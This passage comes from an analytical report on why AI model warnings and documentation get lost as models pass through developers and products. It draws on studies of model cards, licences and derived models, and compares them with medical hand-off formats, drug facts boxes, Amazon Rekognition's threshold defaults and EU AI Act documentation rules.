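Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models. Each model could earn up to 4 points for information about hallucinations, and together the 50 lost 124 of the 200 available points (62%) because of omissions. Some of the other deductions are probably unfair. For example, the scheme marks down even image models if their developers didn't report tests for deception.

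Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between downloads and the amount of safety documentation. The amount depended instead on who had made the model. Meta and Google tended to cover more safety topics, while Alibaba tended to cover fewer for its Qwen models.

Only 106 of the 500 models, or 21.2%, had an acceptable use policy. This count excludes the 96 Qwen models because their cards and licences don't mention the usage policy Alibaba has published. Including them would raise the share to about 40%. A developer who downloads a Qwen model and reads its card and licence won't learn that the policy exists.

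Model cards take little time to write, so developers have little excuse for leaving them empty. In an experiment, Liang and colleagues spent about 40 minutes per card adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. Attracting users is a good reason for developers to write cards, but the researchers didn't test whether the new cards put off anyone who should have chosen another model.

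### Shorter cards for derived models

A derived model is one made by training an existing model further, compressing it or merging it with others. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 146 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, in a family tree five generations deep. A warning from IBM would have to be passed on four times to reach the last generation.

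Laufer and colleagues analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. When a derived model and its parent both had model cards, the derived model's card was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derived models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". Training software can fill in a template for the card, and many people evidently add nothing to it.

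If the new model's card is shorter than the original's, that doesn't prove that an important warning was lost. The original may have included pages of benchmark results that no longer apply, or the new card may link to the original. Further training may have fixed the fault that the warning described. A long card can also omit an important warning.

To show that a warning was lost, a researcher would have to establish that the original developer published it before the derived model came out, that the derived model still has the fault, and that the derived model's documentation neither describes the fault nor refers readers to a page that does. Laufer and colleagues measured length and wording across the whole website, which establishes none of these conditions. Microsoft's page offers the same model, so it meets the first two conditions, but it doesn't meet the third because it refers readers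 to OpenAI's card.

Whisper would suit such a study well because its warning has distinctive wording. A program could search for that wording in the cards of all the models derived from Whisper. The researcher would then read the cards without a match to see whether they paraphrase the warning or link to it, and run the models whose cards do neither on new recordings with long pauses. Any of those models that still invents text would be a confirmed case of a lost warning. Counting these cases would give a rate of loss, which none of these studies provides.

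The study would miss some models, because many developers don't disclose which model they started from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found this information missing for more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face. Some of those are originals that weren't built on another model. For the others, a user can't look up the original warning, however good it was. Horwitz and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct family trees by comparing the numbers inside the models, which change only a little in further training. A researcher could use this method to find unlabelled relatives of Whisper, but it isn't reasonable to expect a clinic to do so.

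### What happens to copyright notices

Copyright notices make a useful comparison because keeping them is a legal duty that takes almost no effort, since a developer only has to copy a file. Most open models come with a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that lets people use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the licence text and the copyright notice.

Hugging Face lists Whisper under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft lists it under MIT. Under either licence, a company that redistributes Whisper must keep the copyright notice but may drop the recommendation against high-risk uses. Chae and colleagues argue that licences like these do not allow restrictions on use, so a developer that adds a separate list of forbidden uses contradicts its own licence.

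Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether people keep the notices. They traced models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of 4,077 models with a permissive label, only 132 (3.2%) came with both the full licence text and a copyright notice, so developers who used the others had no complete set to pass on.

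The researchers then checked whether applications using the compliant models kept the models' notices. Of the 2,104 cases they found, the application kept the notice in 121, or 5.75%. Application developers do know how licences work, because 74.2% of the permissively licensed applications had the right paperwork for their own code.

The 5.75% figure may make breaches of duty look more common than they are. The researchers identified applications by searching for code that loads a model by name. But an application that fetches a model from Hugging Face when it runs isn't necessarily distributing a copy, so its developer may not owe a notice. The researchers also looked for the notice's exact text, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so they counted a reworded credit as missing.

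Some AI licences do restrict how people may use a model, so they are closer to a warning. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined 362,424 links between models and applications. In 35.5% of them, the application's developer had dropped restrictive terms that came with the model, nearly always for a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the links from models with special AI licences led to applications with a licence of the same kind.

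That 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads the licences. The researchers read AI licences as requiring an application to repeat the model's terms, even if its own code has a different licence. When they applied two existing sets of compatibility rules, which weren't designed for AI licences, the share of violations fell to 1.1% under one and 3.2% under the other. The stricter reading is plausible for at least some licences. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes them on to include a copy of the agreement. Yet Laufer and colleagues found that when developers of derived models replaced the Gemma licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

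The 5.75% figure for notices can't be applied directly to safety warnings. Nobody gets hurt when a copyright notice disappears, and an engineer who ignores licence files might still take a warning about invented drugs seriously. But a warning is harder to keep, because someone has to judge whether it still applies and rewrite it for new readers, and no law requires them to. The comparison does make it less realistic to hope that developers will pass on warnings just because it is easy.

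### Why the warning has no owner

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI about the harm their work might do. The interviewees worked at companies from startups to multinationals, at universities and on open-source projects. They readily acknowledged that AI can cause harm, but nearly always thought dealing with it was somebody else's job.

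Widder and Nafus trace this to modular development, in which programmers build software from modules they can use without knowing what is inside. The interviewees divided responsibility the same way, treating whatever lay outside their own module as the responsibility of the people before or after them.

One interviewee, whose work was far from any final product, compared it to making the equipment that makes pipe. If a buyer used that equipment to make gun barrels, the interviewee said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another built machine translation demonstrations from existing parts and released them for others to use. He did not take full responsibility for the parts, because he hadn't made them, and believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a virtual-reality company was much closer to the users, who included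 defence clients, and was glad that programme managers stood between them.

The translation engineer knew that the output could be biased, but he didn't see it as his job to deal with that, because any engineer working on translation would know about the problem. Joseph Kelly had thought much the same about reactor operators before Three Mile Island. If each developer assumes that the next one already knows, a specific fault can go unreported even when everyone is well informed about the general danger.

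Better documents would not have helped every interviewee. One student was building software to detect cancer in X-ray images but didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like or how it produced the data. Widder and Nafus doubt that he could have understood a fuller description of the dataset; he needed to talk to someone who took X-rays.

Some interviewees did feel responsible, usually because they knew their customers or feared for their reputation. One worked on a framework that his company offered both as a free download and through email sign-up. He preferred sign-up because the company could stay in touch with its users. That contact would be useful when testers find a fault after release. In one month of 2024, people downloaded one version of Whisper from Hugging Face more than 4.2 million times. OpenAI can correct the model card, but it has no obvious way to reach those who have already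 built on the model.

The researchers interviewed only 27 people, some of them existing contacts, so we can't tell how common these attitudes are. They also asked about harm in general and didn't require anyone to explain what they had done with a particular warning from a supplier. The interviews therefore suggest why warnings don't get passed on, but they don't document a case where this happened.

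*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a later work on AI supply chains, describes the same problem from the user's side. It gives three reasons why a company may not know about risks in a system it uses: suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when someone combines several parts. Nabla's product could have the third kind of risk. An invented sentence might look odd in a raw transcript, but a second model could turn it into a tidy line in a medical note, where it is much harder to spot.

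*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which companies keep few common records and each can plausibly blame another. That is too harsh on Nabla, which spent years working on a problem it had inherited. But repairing a model doesn't tell people about the faults that remain. OpenAI left the testing to whoever built on Whisper. Nabla did the testing but left the final check to doctors, who usually had no recording and had to rely on memory.

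Each of these steps is defensible, but together they left the last check to the people who knew least about the model. OpenAI didn't know which clinics would end up using Whisper, and the clinics had little reason to read the model card for a model they hadn't bought. Nabla knew both the model's history and the clinics using it, so it was best placed to pass on the warning, but Whisper's licence didn't require it to tell them anything.

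## Which formats preserved warnings in medicine

Nabla could have warned clinicians about invented text in a training session, on a printed card, or in a message that appeared before they signed each note. AI developers have little evidence on which of these would work best, but medical researchers have tested similar formats for more than twenty years. Their studies measure whether information survives a series of hand-offs, whether readers understand it, and whether they act on it. A format can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another, since readers may misunderstand a complete printed sheet, and a doctor may understand a warning but still prescribe the drug.

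### Speech, notes and a printed sheet

Hospital staff hand off patients at every change of shift. The nurse who is leaving tells the next one what is wrong with each patient and what to watch for, and some of this gets lost. Friesen, White and Byers, in *Handoffs*, a chapter of a handbook for nurses, describe a 2005 experiment by Pothier and colleagues, who passed information about 12 fictional patients through five simulated hand-offs in a row. They compared three methods:

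| Method | Share of information retained |
| --- | --- |
| Speech alone | 0% to 26% |
| Speech, with the receiver taking notes | 31% to 58% |
| Speech, with a printed sheet about the patients | 96% to 100% |

People who relied on speech alone also introduced incorrect information, which didn't happen with either of the other methods.

The printed sheet's near-perfect result is unsurprising, because the facts were already on the paper and the participants only had to pass it on. Passing on the original document is still useful, because the recipient doesn't have to depend on the sender's memory. In the invented clinic case, the product manager could have attached the test report to the launch brief in a few seconds, and the technical writer would then have had the 4% figure for long pauses.

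But a sheet preserves mistakes just as well. In another study that Friesen and colleagues cite, 67% of the sheets doctors used to hand off patients contained errors, such as a missing allergy or the wrong medication. Pothier's team prepared its sheet in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether busy staff would fill one in correctly.

### What people remember without the form

A nurse can have a complete sheet and still not know what it says. In *Measurement of Information Transfer During Simulated Sequential Complete Shift-to-Shift Intraoperative Handoffs*, Schiavi, Mershon and colleagues (2023) tested what people remembered in 32 chains of hand-offs at Johns Hopkins, with 52 trainee anaesthetists in 2017 and 50 in 2019.

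The researchers invented a patient with a complicated medical history who was midway through spine surgery. They chose 25 facts that could lead to harm if passed on incompletely or incorrectly. The first trainee in each chain received the whole case by email the day before, then briefed a second trainee, who briefed a third, and so on for up to four hand-offs. Trainees in half of the chains worked from memory, and the rest used a form that hospital software had filled in from the patient's electronic record.

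The trainees spent five minutes on unrelated exam questions before each hand-off, to imitate a busy operating room. After handing off, they took a memory test without the form. Each fact was worth up to two points, for a maximum of 50.

The form raised scores by almost 7 points overall. The first trainees averaged 35.5 in the chains with the form and 26.7 in those without it. Scores then fell by about 4 points per hand-off, and the form made no detectable difference to this rate of loss.

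The form's clearest benefit was preventing near-total losses. The lowest score in any chain with the form was 12 out of 50. Without it, 19 of 69 scores were below 12, and five were only 1 or 2. For safety warnings, this may matter more than the average score, because one doctor who remembers almost nothing about a patient is more dangerous than several who have each forgotten a detail.

In several chains with the form, a later trainee scored higher than an earlier one. This never happened in the chains without the form. Presumably the later trainee noticed something on the form that the earlier one had forgotten. A later reader can recover a caveat that an earlier one missed if the original is still attached.

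The largest loss came before any information reached the second person. The first trainees had a day to study the case, and even those with the form missed 14.5 of the 50 points, a larger loss than three hand-offs would cause. A product manager who writes a launch brief from memory a day after reading the test report will probably lose a lot too.

These results are compatible with Pothier's, because his participants could refer to the sheet while passing on the information, whereas Schiavi's team took the form away before testing anyone. A complete document therefore helps most if readers can see it when they make the decision. For the clinic, that means showing the warning about drug doses on the dictation screen, so that doctors don't have to remember it from a training day.

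Alongside items such as drugs and fluids, the Johns Hopkins form also had a line for "fears", where staff could record a worry before they could prove it. Schiavi and colleagues didn't measure whether this line changed anyone's decisions. The testers who felt that OpenAI's GPT-4o update was slightly off could have recorded that concern on a similar line.

Gains are likely to be smaller outside a simulation. *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, a pilot study, compared how much information operating-room staff left out of hand-offs before and after they started using a checklist. Omissions fell from 17.3% to 14% among the staff who fetch supplies and from 18% to 12.1% among those who pass instruments to the surgeon. Even with the checklist, the worst hand-off omitted 72% of the information.

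The kind of information also matters. *Measured and perceived handover effectiveness among nurse, paramedic and medical students* reports a simulation in which the heaviest losses were in how the patient had responded to treatment and in background details, which is what caveats often are.

### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, who had found that important facts in drug reviews never reached the label, designed a format to help readers understand them. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes this format, a one-page summary of a drug's benefits and harms for one use. Its main part is a table in which each row is an outcome, such as a heart attack or nausea, and two columns give the percentage of people who had that outcome with and without the drug.

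Their example is Abilify, which doctors can add to an antidepressant that hasn't worked well enough. The box combines two six-week trials. The differences between patients who took Abilify and those who took a placebo were:

| Outcome | Difference with Abilify |
| --- | --- |
| Improvement in depression score | 3 points more, on a 60-point scale |
| Clinically important improvement | 11 more patients in every 100 |
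| Akathisia, a severe inability to keep still | 21 more patients in every 100 |
| Substantial weight gain | 4 more patients in every 100 |

The drug caused akathisia in almost twice as many patients as it substantially helped. Readers could not learn this from the magazine advertisement, because it gave no figures for the benefit and listed akathisia with headaches and nausea. Even if every word of such an advertisement is true and it includes the warning, readers still can't tell which side effect should worry them.

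Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested the box in two randomised trials published in 2009. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, the heartburn drug trial had 231 participants and the heart drug trial had 219. They were aged 35 to 70 and answered by post. Everyone saw advertisements for two drugs with made-up names and real data. One group also received facts boxes, while the other received the usual small print.

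In the heartburn trial, 68% of the people with facts boxes chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those without. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* also reports how well people understood the drugs' benefits. In the same trial, 70% of the people with boxes recognised that one drug was a lot more effective than the other, compared with 8% of those without. In the heart trial, 72% with boxes and 9% without correctly identified how much a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, and 65% of those without boxes overestimated its benefit at least tenfold.

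These are very large effects for a change of layout. But in the heartburn trial, understanding rose by 62 percentage points and correct choices by only 37. Some people picked the better drug without knowing how much better it was, and some who saw the figures still chose the worse one. The choice was also hypothetical, so nobody had to take the drug, pay for it or disagree with a doctor.

Two later trials, each with 2,944 people, tested details of the format. In one, percentages alone worked as well as percentages combined with frequencies, and sometimes better, so the researchers dropped the frequencies. The other tested short notes about what researchers did not know. With a note that lowering cholesterol doesn't necessarily prevent heart attacks, 71% chose a drug shown to reduce heart attacks over one shown only to lower cholesterol, compared with 59% without the note. A note that the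 safety of a new drug is less certain raised the share who chose an equally effective older drug from 34% to 53%.

The trial of explanations is probably the most relevant of these studies to AI, because test teams often have to tell readers that they haven't tested something, and people tend to read silence as good news. In the trial, adding a sentence that explained why the gap mattered changed the choices of 12 to 19 people in every 100. "We have not tested drug doses" might work better if followed by a sentence such as "The model may write down a dose that nobody said."

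Schwartz and Woloshin had a stake in the results. They developed the format, and they declared a conflict of interest because they own shares in Informulary, a company they founded. Their trials also tested members of the public, so doctors or hospital purchasing managers might benefit less from the format. Still, because the trials assigned participants at random, they are the strongest evidence here that a written format helps people understand.

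### Why drug labels didn't change

An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously in favour of requiring facts boxes in printed advertisements and package inserts, according to Wiencke. Congress then directed the FDA, in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, to determine whether standardised numerical summaries would "improve health care decision-making", according to the agency. By 2012 the FDA had three studies and a literature review under way. Schwartz and Woloshin reported in 2013 that the agency wanted another three to five years.

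The FDA had some reason for caution. It first questioned whether consumers could understand the numbers, though in an early study 97% of people read percentages from the table correctly. Somebody also has to choose which trials and side effects to include on the one-page table, and a bad choice could mislead millions of patients. Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook to standardise these choices and tried it with seven FDA reviewers.

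The delay suggests that good evidence for a format isn't enough to get it adopted. In the meantime, a drug company had little reason to volunteer a table in which the harm looked larger than the benefit. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to leave the box out of a launch page.

### A clear warning that doctors ignored

Cisapride, a drug for stomach problems, could cause life-threatening irregular heartbeats in patients who took certain other medicines or had certain diseases. In June 1998 the FDA expanded the boxed warning on its label to cover these patients, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Smalley and colleagues compared prescriptions in the year before and the year after, in a state Medicaid programme and two managed care organisations.

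Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to drug safety, reports that 60% of patients on cisapride in the Medicaid programme should not have been taking it, according to the label. A year later the figure was 58%. The reduction across the whole study was also only about two percentage points.

This warning went to the people who could act on it and identified the patients at risk. A doctor didn't need to interpret a percentage or understand how the drug affected the heart. Some doctors who kept prescribing cisapride to these patients may not have read the letter or known what else the patients were taking. Others may have seen no problems in patients who had used the drug for years and concluded that the risk was low. Prescription records can't show which explanation is right.

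The percentages could also understate any improvement. Suppose that 1,000 patients take cisapride and 600 of them are at risk. If doctors take 200 patients off the drug, including 136 of those at risk, the number at risk falls by 23%, but the share at risk falls only from 60% to 58% (464 of 800). A 1995 letter had already described some of the dangerous combinations, so the most careful doctors may have changed their prescribing before the study began. Even so, more than half of the Medicaid patients still on cisapride were taking it against its label, which is a poor result for a boxed warning.

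Cisapride left the US market in July 2000, after further warnings about deaths. Withdrawing the drug worked because thousands of doctors no longer had to remember a list of contraindications. The equivalent for AI is to switch off a dangerous feature, which protects even users who never read the help page.

### Alerts at the moment of decision

A letter arrives weeks or months before the doctor sees a patient it applies to. Electronic prescribing systems can instead show a warning just as the doctor orders a dangerous combination of drugs. But clinicians override a large share of these alerts, partly because many concern minor or familiar risks. An override can be the right decision, so a high override rate doesn't by itself mean that patients are in danger. Still, a habit of dismissing harmless alerts makes it easier to dismiss a serious one.

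The hypothetical speech model shows why a better alert is hard to design. A reminder to check every transcript would cover all 100 invented passages in the 10,000 test segments, but doctors would soon stop noticing it. If the software instead flagged only the 1,000 segments with a long pause, doctors would have to check just a tenth of the text. But 960 of those flags would be false alarms, and 60 of the invented passages would go unflagged. Doctors might also trust unflagged text more than before.

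Whether this is an improvement depends on how many flags doctors check. If they check half of the flagged segments, but only one in a hundred segments when all carry the same reminder, they would find about 20 inventions with the flags and one with the general reminder. A developer could measure this in a trial with real transcripts, but not by counting how many users saw the reminder.

### I-PASS

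Hospitals had tried many ways to improve hand-offs before 2014, with little agreement on what worked. An Australian review of 777 papers, described by Friesen and colleagues, found 27 that met its criteria and identified no best practice. The most ambitious test since then is of I-PASS, a programme for doctors in training. Its name is a mnemonic for the five parts of a hand-off. The examples in the table are invented.

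| Part | What the doctors say about a child with asthma |
| --- | --- |
| Illness severity | "Stable, but she needs watching." |
| Patient summary | "Six years old, admitted last night, breathing better since treatment." |
| Action list | "Check her oxygen level at midnight." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "If it drops, restart the nebuliser and call the senior doctor." |
| Synthesis by receiver | "So I check her at midnight, and if her oxygen is low I restart treatment and call for help." |

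The order is sensible because the severity comes first, so the listener knows how much attention to pay before the details start. In contrast, the most important fact on the NASA slide about Columbia's damaged wing was on the last line.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested the I-PASS handoff programme at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing it, and measured again for six months at the same time of year. The hospitals started in three waves. Research nurses looked for errors in the records of 10,740 admissions. Two doctors classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

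| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, or about one fewer case of harm for every 70 admissions. Unpreventable harm hardly changed. Healthier patients or poorer record-keeping would probably have reduced it too, so neither is likely to explain the improvement. The hand-offs took about 2.5 minutes per patient, almost the same as before.

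The study had no control group of hospitals, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. The improvement was also very uneven. Two hospitals began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, while none of the others had more than 26. According to the study's figures for each hospital, those two account for roughly two thirds of the errors avoided. They may have had the most to gain from better hand-offs, or their first six months may have been unusually bad.

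Hand-offs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not fall significantly at three of them. At one of those three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, possibly by chance. Judging a format by how complete the documents are can therefore mislead, since a hospital that measured only its paperwork would have concluded that the format had worked.

The researchers can't tell how much of the benefit came from the five-part format, because they introduced several changes at once. The trainees attended a two-hour workshop, practised hand-offs for an hour and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors watched them and gave feedback, and the hospitals ran a campaign with posters and a logo. A hospital that only printed the five headings on a form shouldn't expect a 30% drop in preventable harm. Researchers would have to compare hospitals that used the form alone with others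 that used the whole programme to isolate the form's effect.

I-PASS later spread to 32 hospitals, including some for adults and some outside universities. Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you* and Harvard Medical School's *improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half* both report that harmful events fell by almost half. Both describe the same study by the programme's own developers, so they don't confirm each other. Schiavi and colleagues note that randomised trials have generally found that better hand-offs make clinicians more satisfied, but have had difficulty showing a benefit for patients.

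### What repeating back can catch

The last part of I-PASS requires the receiver to answer, which no printed warning can do. The simplest version is called read-back, and Friesen and colleagues give an example. A laboratory technician phones a nurse with a result. The nurse asks whether it is for Mrs Marie White, and the technician replies that it is for Mr Tom Green, whose potassium level is 5.1. The nurse then repeats the correct name and number. Without the nurse's question, the result could have ended up in the wrong patient's record. Since 2006, a national safety goal set by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required them to give staff a chance to ask questions at hand-offs.

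Read-back catches mishearing, but a person can repeat a sentence without understanding it. The I-PASS synthesis is more demanding because the receiver summarises the case and the plan. If the incoming doctor leaves out the midnight check, the outgoing doctor can correct the omission immediately. After the programme started, receivers repeated information back significantly more often at all nine hospitals. The study doesn't show how many errors this prevented.

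A tester at an AI company could also give a product manager at the same company the main results, listen to the manager summarize them, and notice if the manager had taken "we do not know how the model handles doses" to mean that dose handling was a feature planned for next quarter. This would take a few minutes. A sales engineer could do the same with a large customer before the customer signs a contract.

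Checking a reader's understanding in conversation won't work when the developer never meets the reader. OpenAI can't talk to everyone who downloads Whisper from Hugging Face. A website could ask users a question about the model's limits before a download, but many would click through it, and nobody would be there to correct a wrong answer. For these readers, written formats have to work on their own.

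### What could carry over to AI documents

The facts box is the best candidate for readers the developer will never meet, because people in the trials read it at home with nobody to explain it. But each box covers one use of a drug, while people use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of tasks. A developer would have to write separate boxes for the main uses, or leave that work to the company that builds a product for clinics.

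The second column of the box would be hard to fill in for AI. Drug trials include a placebo group, so the box can show what happens without the drug. For the speech model, the equivalent is how often doctors make mistakes when they write their own notes. Without that figure, a clinic can't tell whether a model with a 1% rate of invented text is worse than its present system. The figures in a drug facts box come mainly from the FDA's reviews, whereas an AI developer would usually supply its own.

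The printed sheet should also work for AI documentation, since keeping the original attached requires no conversation. But people also talked during the hand-offs that produced its near-perfect result, so Pothier's experiment didn't test the sheet alone. The form at Johns Hopkins worked partly because software filled it in from the patient's record. An AI company could likewise have software copy test results straight into its launch brief, so that nobody shortens "4% after long pauses" to "accuracy may dip".

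Model cards could easily copy one small rule from the I-PASS study, which counted an action list as complete only if it contained tasks or an explicit statement that there was nothing to do. On many model cards, an empty limitations section could mean that the developer found no problems, didn't look for any, or didn't bother to fill it in. If developers had to write "not tested" when they hadn't looked, readers could at least tell these cases apart.

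In the hospital studies, the nurse or doctor handing off a patient had no reason to make the patient sound healthier, and both people in the conversation had similar training. AI warnings often pass through people in a different position, such as a salesperson who may lose a bonus by passing one on. Nobody has shown that a form or a read-back keeps information intact when the sender would benefit from losing it. Merck's sales training for Vioxx suggests that it might not, since the company's standard card and fixed script helped representatives avoid the subject of heart attacks.

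Responsibility also moves differently. Friesen and colleagues use a definition of a hand-off in which authority and responsibility for the patient pass to the receiver along with the information. The incoming nurse has a strong reason to ask questions, because within minutes she or he will be at the bedside dealing with whatever the last shift forgot to mention. The clinic's purchasing manager received the warning about prescriptions but would never dictate a prescription, and could have repeated the warning word for word and still just written "noted".

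## Formats and duties for AI documentation

A better template would not have helped the clinic's purchasing manager, but other warnings are lost earlier. Readers may not understand the model card, the next company may write its own, or the developer may change a document without telling anyone. AI researchers and regulators have proposed remedies for all of these problems but tested only a few, mostly by asking people whether they liked them.

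### Cards that readers can explore

A standard model card gives every reader the same text. A layered document starts with a short summary and lets readers open the technical details. Google's Data Cards, a format for describing datasets, work this way. An interactive model card also lets readers try the model.

*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) describes an interactive model card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. The researchers first showed mock-ups to ten experts in fields such as machine learning and ethics. All ten doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard card or know what to do with it. The researchers then built a working version and interviewed 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science.

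The standard card did even worse than the researchers expected. After exploring it, almost half of the analysts couldn't correctly say what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly weren't confident in their answer. The confusion arose partly because the information was split between two cards, one for the original model and one for the version trained further. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro could cause the same problem because it refers readers to an earlier card.

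The interactive card began with the model's task in plain words, followed by a few bullet points, and hid the technical details until the reader asked for them. Readers could type their own sentences, see the model's answer and disagree with it. The card also alerted them when a result for a group of people was based on too few examples. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

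These results probably overstate the benefit of the interactive card. Every analyst saw the standard card first and then got a demonstration of the interactive one, so a second look and some help may explain part of the improvement. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone chose or used a model more sensibly. Some of the popular features didn't require interaction. Thirteen analysts praised the layout and six praised the language, and a developer could quickly improve both on a standard card.

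The interactive card helped much less with warnings. It included sample sentences for exploring ethically difficult cases, but only four analysts thought these might start a discussion. One analyst asked about unintended uses, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Another thought "bias" was a technical term unrelated to discrimination. Crisan and colleagues concluded that these topics were too ambiguous for readers to act on. A warning such as "Do not use it for prescriptions" should be easier to follow because it names the use.

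Trying a model is also a poor way to discover a rare failure. A doctor who tests the hypothetical speech model on one recording with a long pause has a 96% chance of seeing no invented text, and may be reassured. An interactive card for that model should therefore include recordings on which it failed.

### Templates written with their readers

To make one of IBM's FactSheets, a team first asks the people who will read the document what they need to know, then writes a template for them, fills it in and asks what is still missing. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *A Field Study of a Human-Centered Process for Increasing AI Transparency*, followed an IBM healthcare group that tried this on four models over three months. One of the models predicts a hospital patient's risk of death. The researchers interviewed six people who wrote the documents and ten who read them.

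One data scientist skipped the conversations with readers to save time, and then had to rewrite much of the document. The team's final template has several fields that would help a tester, including the conditions under which the model performs poorly and how much error its use can tolerate. Another field, "Discontinue Use If", covers when to stop using a model. Model cards rarely include this information. When they give such advice, it is usually about when not to start using a model.

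Readers rated the finished FactSheets highly, and nine of the ten preferred them to their earlier documentation. But the reader with regulatory duties said the FactSheet didn't list known risks or what the team had done about them. Two others couldn't tell what counted as a good or bad test score, and three wanted more about how the model differed from its competitors. Good ratings therefore don't prove that a document includes the warnings it should, since most readers notice only the gaps that affect their own work.

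Staff also reused the text. One consultant liked being able to copy an approved paragraph into a client's document. This should reduce the inconsistencies that arise when each department writes its own description. But the team had shortened the description of the problem the model solves so that colleagues could paste it into customer material, and the limitations were in other fields. A team that expects people to copy one paragraph should include the most important limitation in it.

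The study's main weakness is that the researchers were evaluating their own company's format. They interviewed participants within two weeks of each FactSheet or draft and relied on the participants' memories of the process. So they couldn't find out whether staff kept the documents up to date, or whether the documents changed how anyone used a model.

### Warnings that travel with the model

A team can't interview everyone who will download a model the way it can interview coworkers. Chae and colleagues designed a safety card for models that anyone can download and alter. It has one space for known failures, which developers are told to describe specifically, and another for anything they did not test or tested too little. In the speech-model case, the missing drug doses belong in the second space. The card also includes a contact for safety concerns and the date of the next review.

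A notice on the card says that its safety results apply only to this release of the model. Anyone who trains the model further must update or replace the card. They may refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. These rules should prevent outdated claims from spreading.

But a developer writing a new card might leave out a warning that still applies, such as the one in the copied Whisper card. A safer rule would be to keep the original warning, labelled with the model version it describes, until someone tests whether the new model has the same fault.

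Chae and colleagues also want websites such as Hugging Face to store these fields in a form that software can read. A website could then copy a warning to a derived model's page, or alert the developer when a field is empty. Software companies already use machine-readable lists of components to find every product that contains a faulty part. Two common formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, have added optional fields for an AI model's limitations.

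A hospital with such lists could search all its software for a speech model known to invent text, but only if each supplier declared the model it used. The study of family trees on Hugging Face found that many don't. Chae and colleagues haven't tested whether their card changes what downstream developers do, but they suggest experiments to find out.

### Amazon's advice and Amazon's default

A developer can also build a limit into the product. Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, illustrates the difference between advice and a default setting. It compares a photo with a collection of faces and gives each possible match a similarity score. Customers can choose the minimum score for the matches they see, and the default was 80%.

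In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition service, at its default 80% confidence threshold, to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The service wrongly matched 28 members, or about 5%. Amazon objected that the 80% threshold was meant for everyday uses and that it advised police to use at least 95%. Within days, the company said it recommended 99%.

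Few police forces are known to have used Amazon's service. One of the best known, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told the technology site Gizmodo in January 2019 that it neither set nor used a threshold. Its officers saw the five most similar faces for each search, however low the scores were, so Amazon's advice had no effect on their searches.

A default threshold of 99% for police accounts would have had a big advantage over a recommendation in a guide, because somebody would have had to lower it deliberately and might have had to explain why. But users can still change a default, and only an enforced minimum would have stopped a determined user.

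A high threshold also hides some correct matches. The sheriff's office could reasonably say that it treated the results as leads for officers to check. Amazon also sold the same service for organising photos, where 80% may be a sensible setting, so it would have had to ask each customer how they planned to use it. This is a single case, and nobody compared similar police forces with different defaults. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of the service for a year, and later extended the suspension.

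### What EU law sends to whom

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to downstream developers and, on request, to regulators. It also requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems to give their customers instructions for use.

To meet the first duty, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has columns for the AI Office (which supervises these models for the Commission), national authorities, and downstream developers, showing which of them should receive each fact. Regulators get their information only if the AI Office asks for it, while downstream developers should get theirs without asking. The table groups the AI Office and national authorities together as regulators.

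| Information | Regulators, on request | Downstream developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses or restricted uses | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier models this one was built from | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned the training data | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer looked for biases in that data | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main choices in training | Yes | No |
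| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | Yes |
| Measured failures and known limitations | No field | No field |

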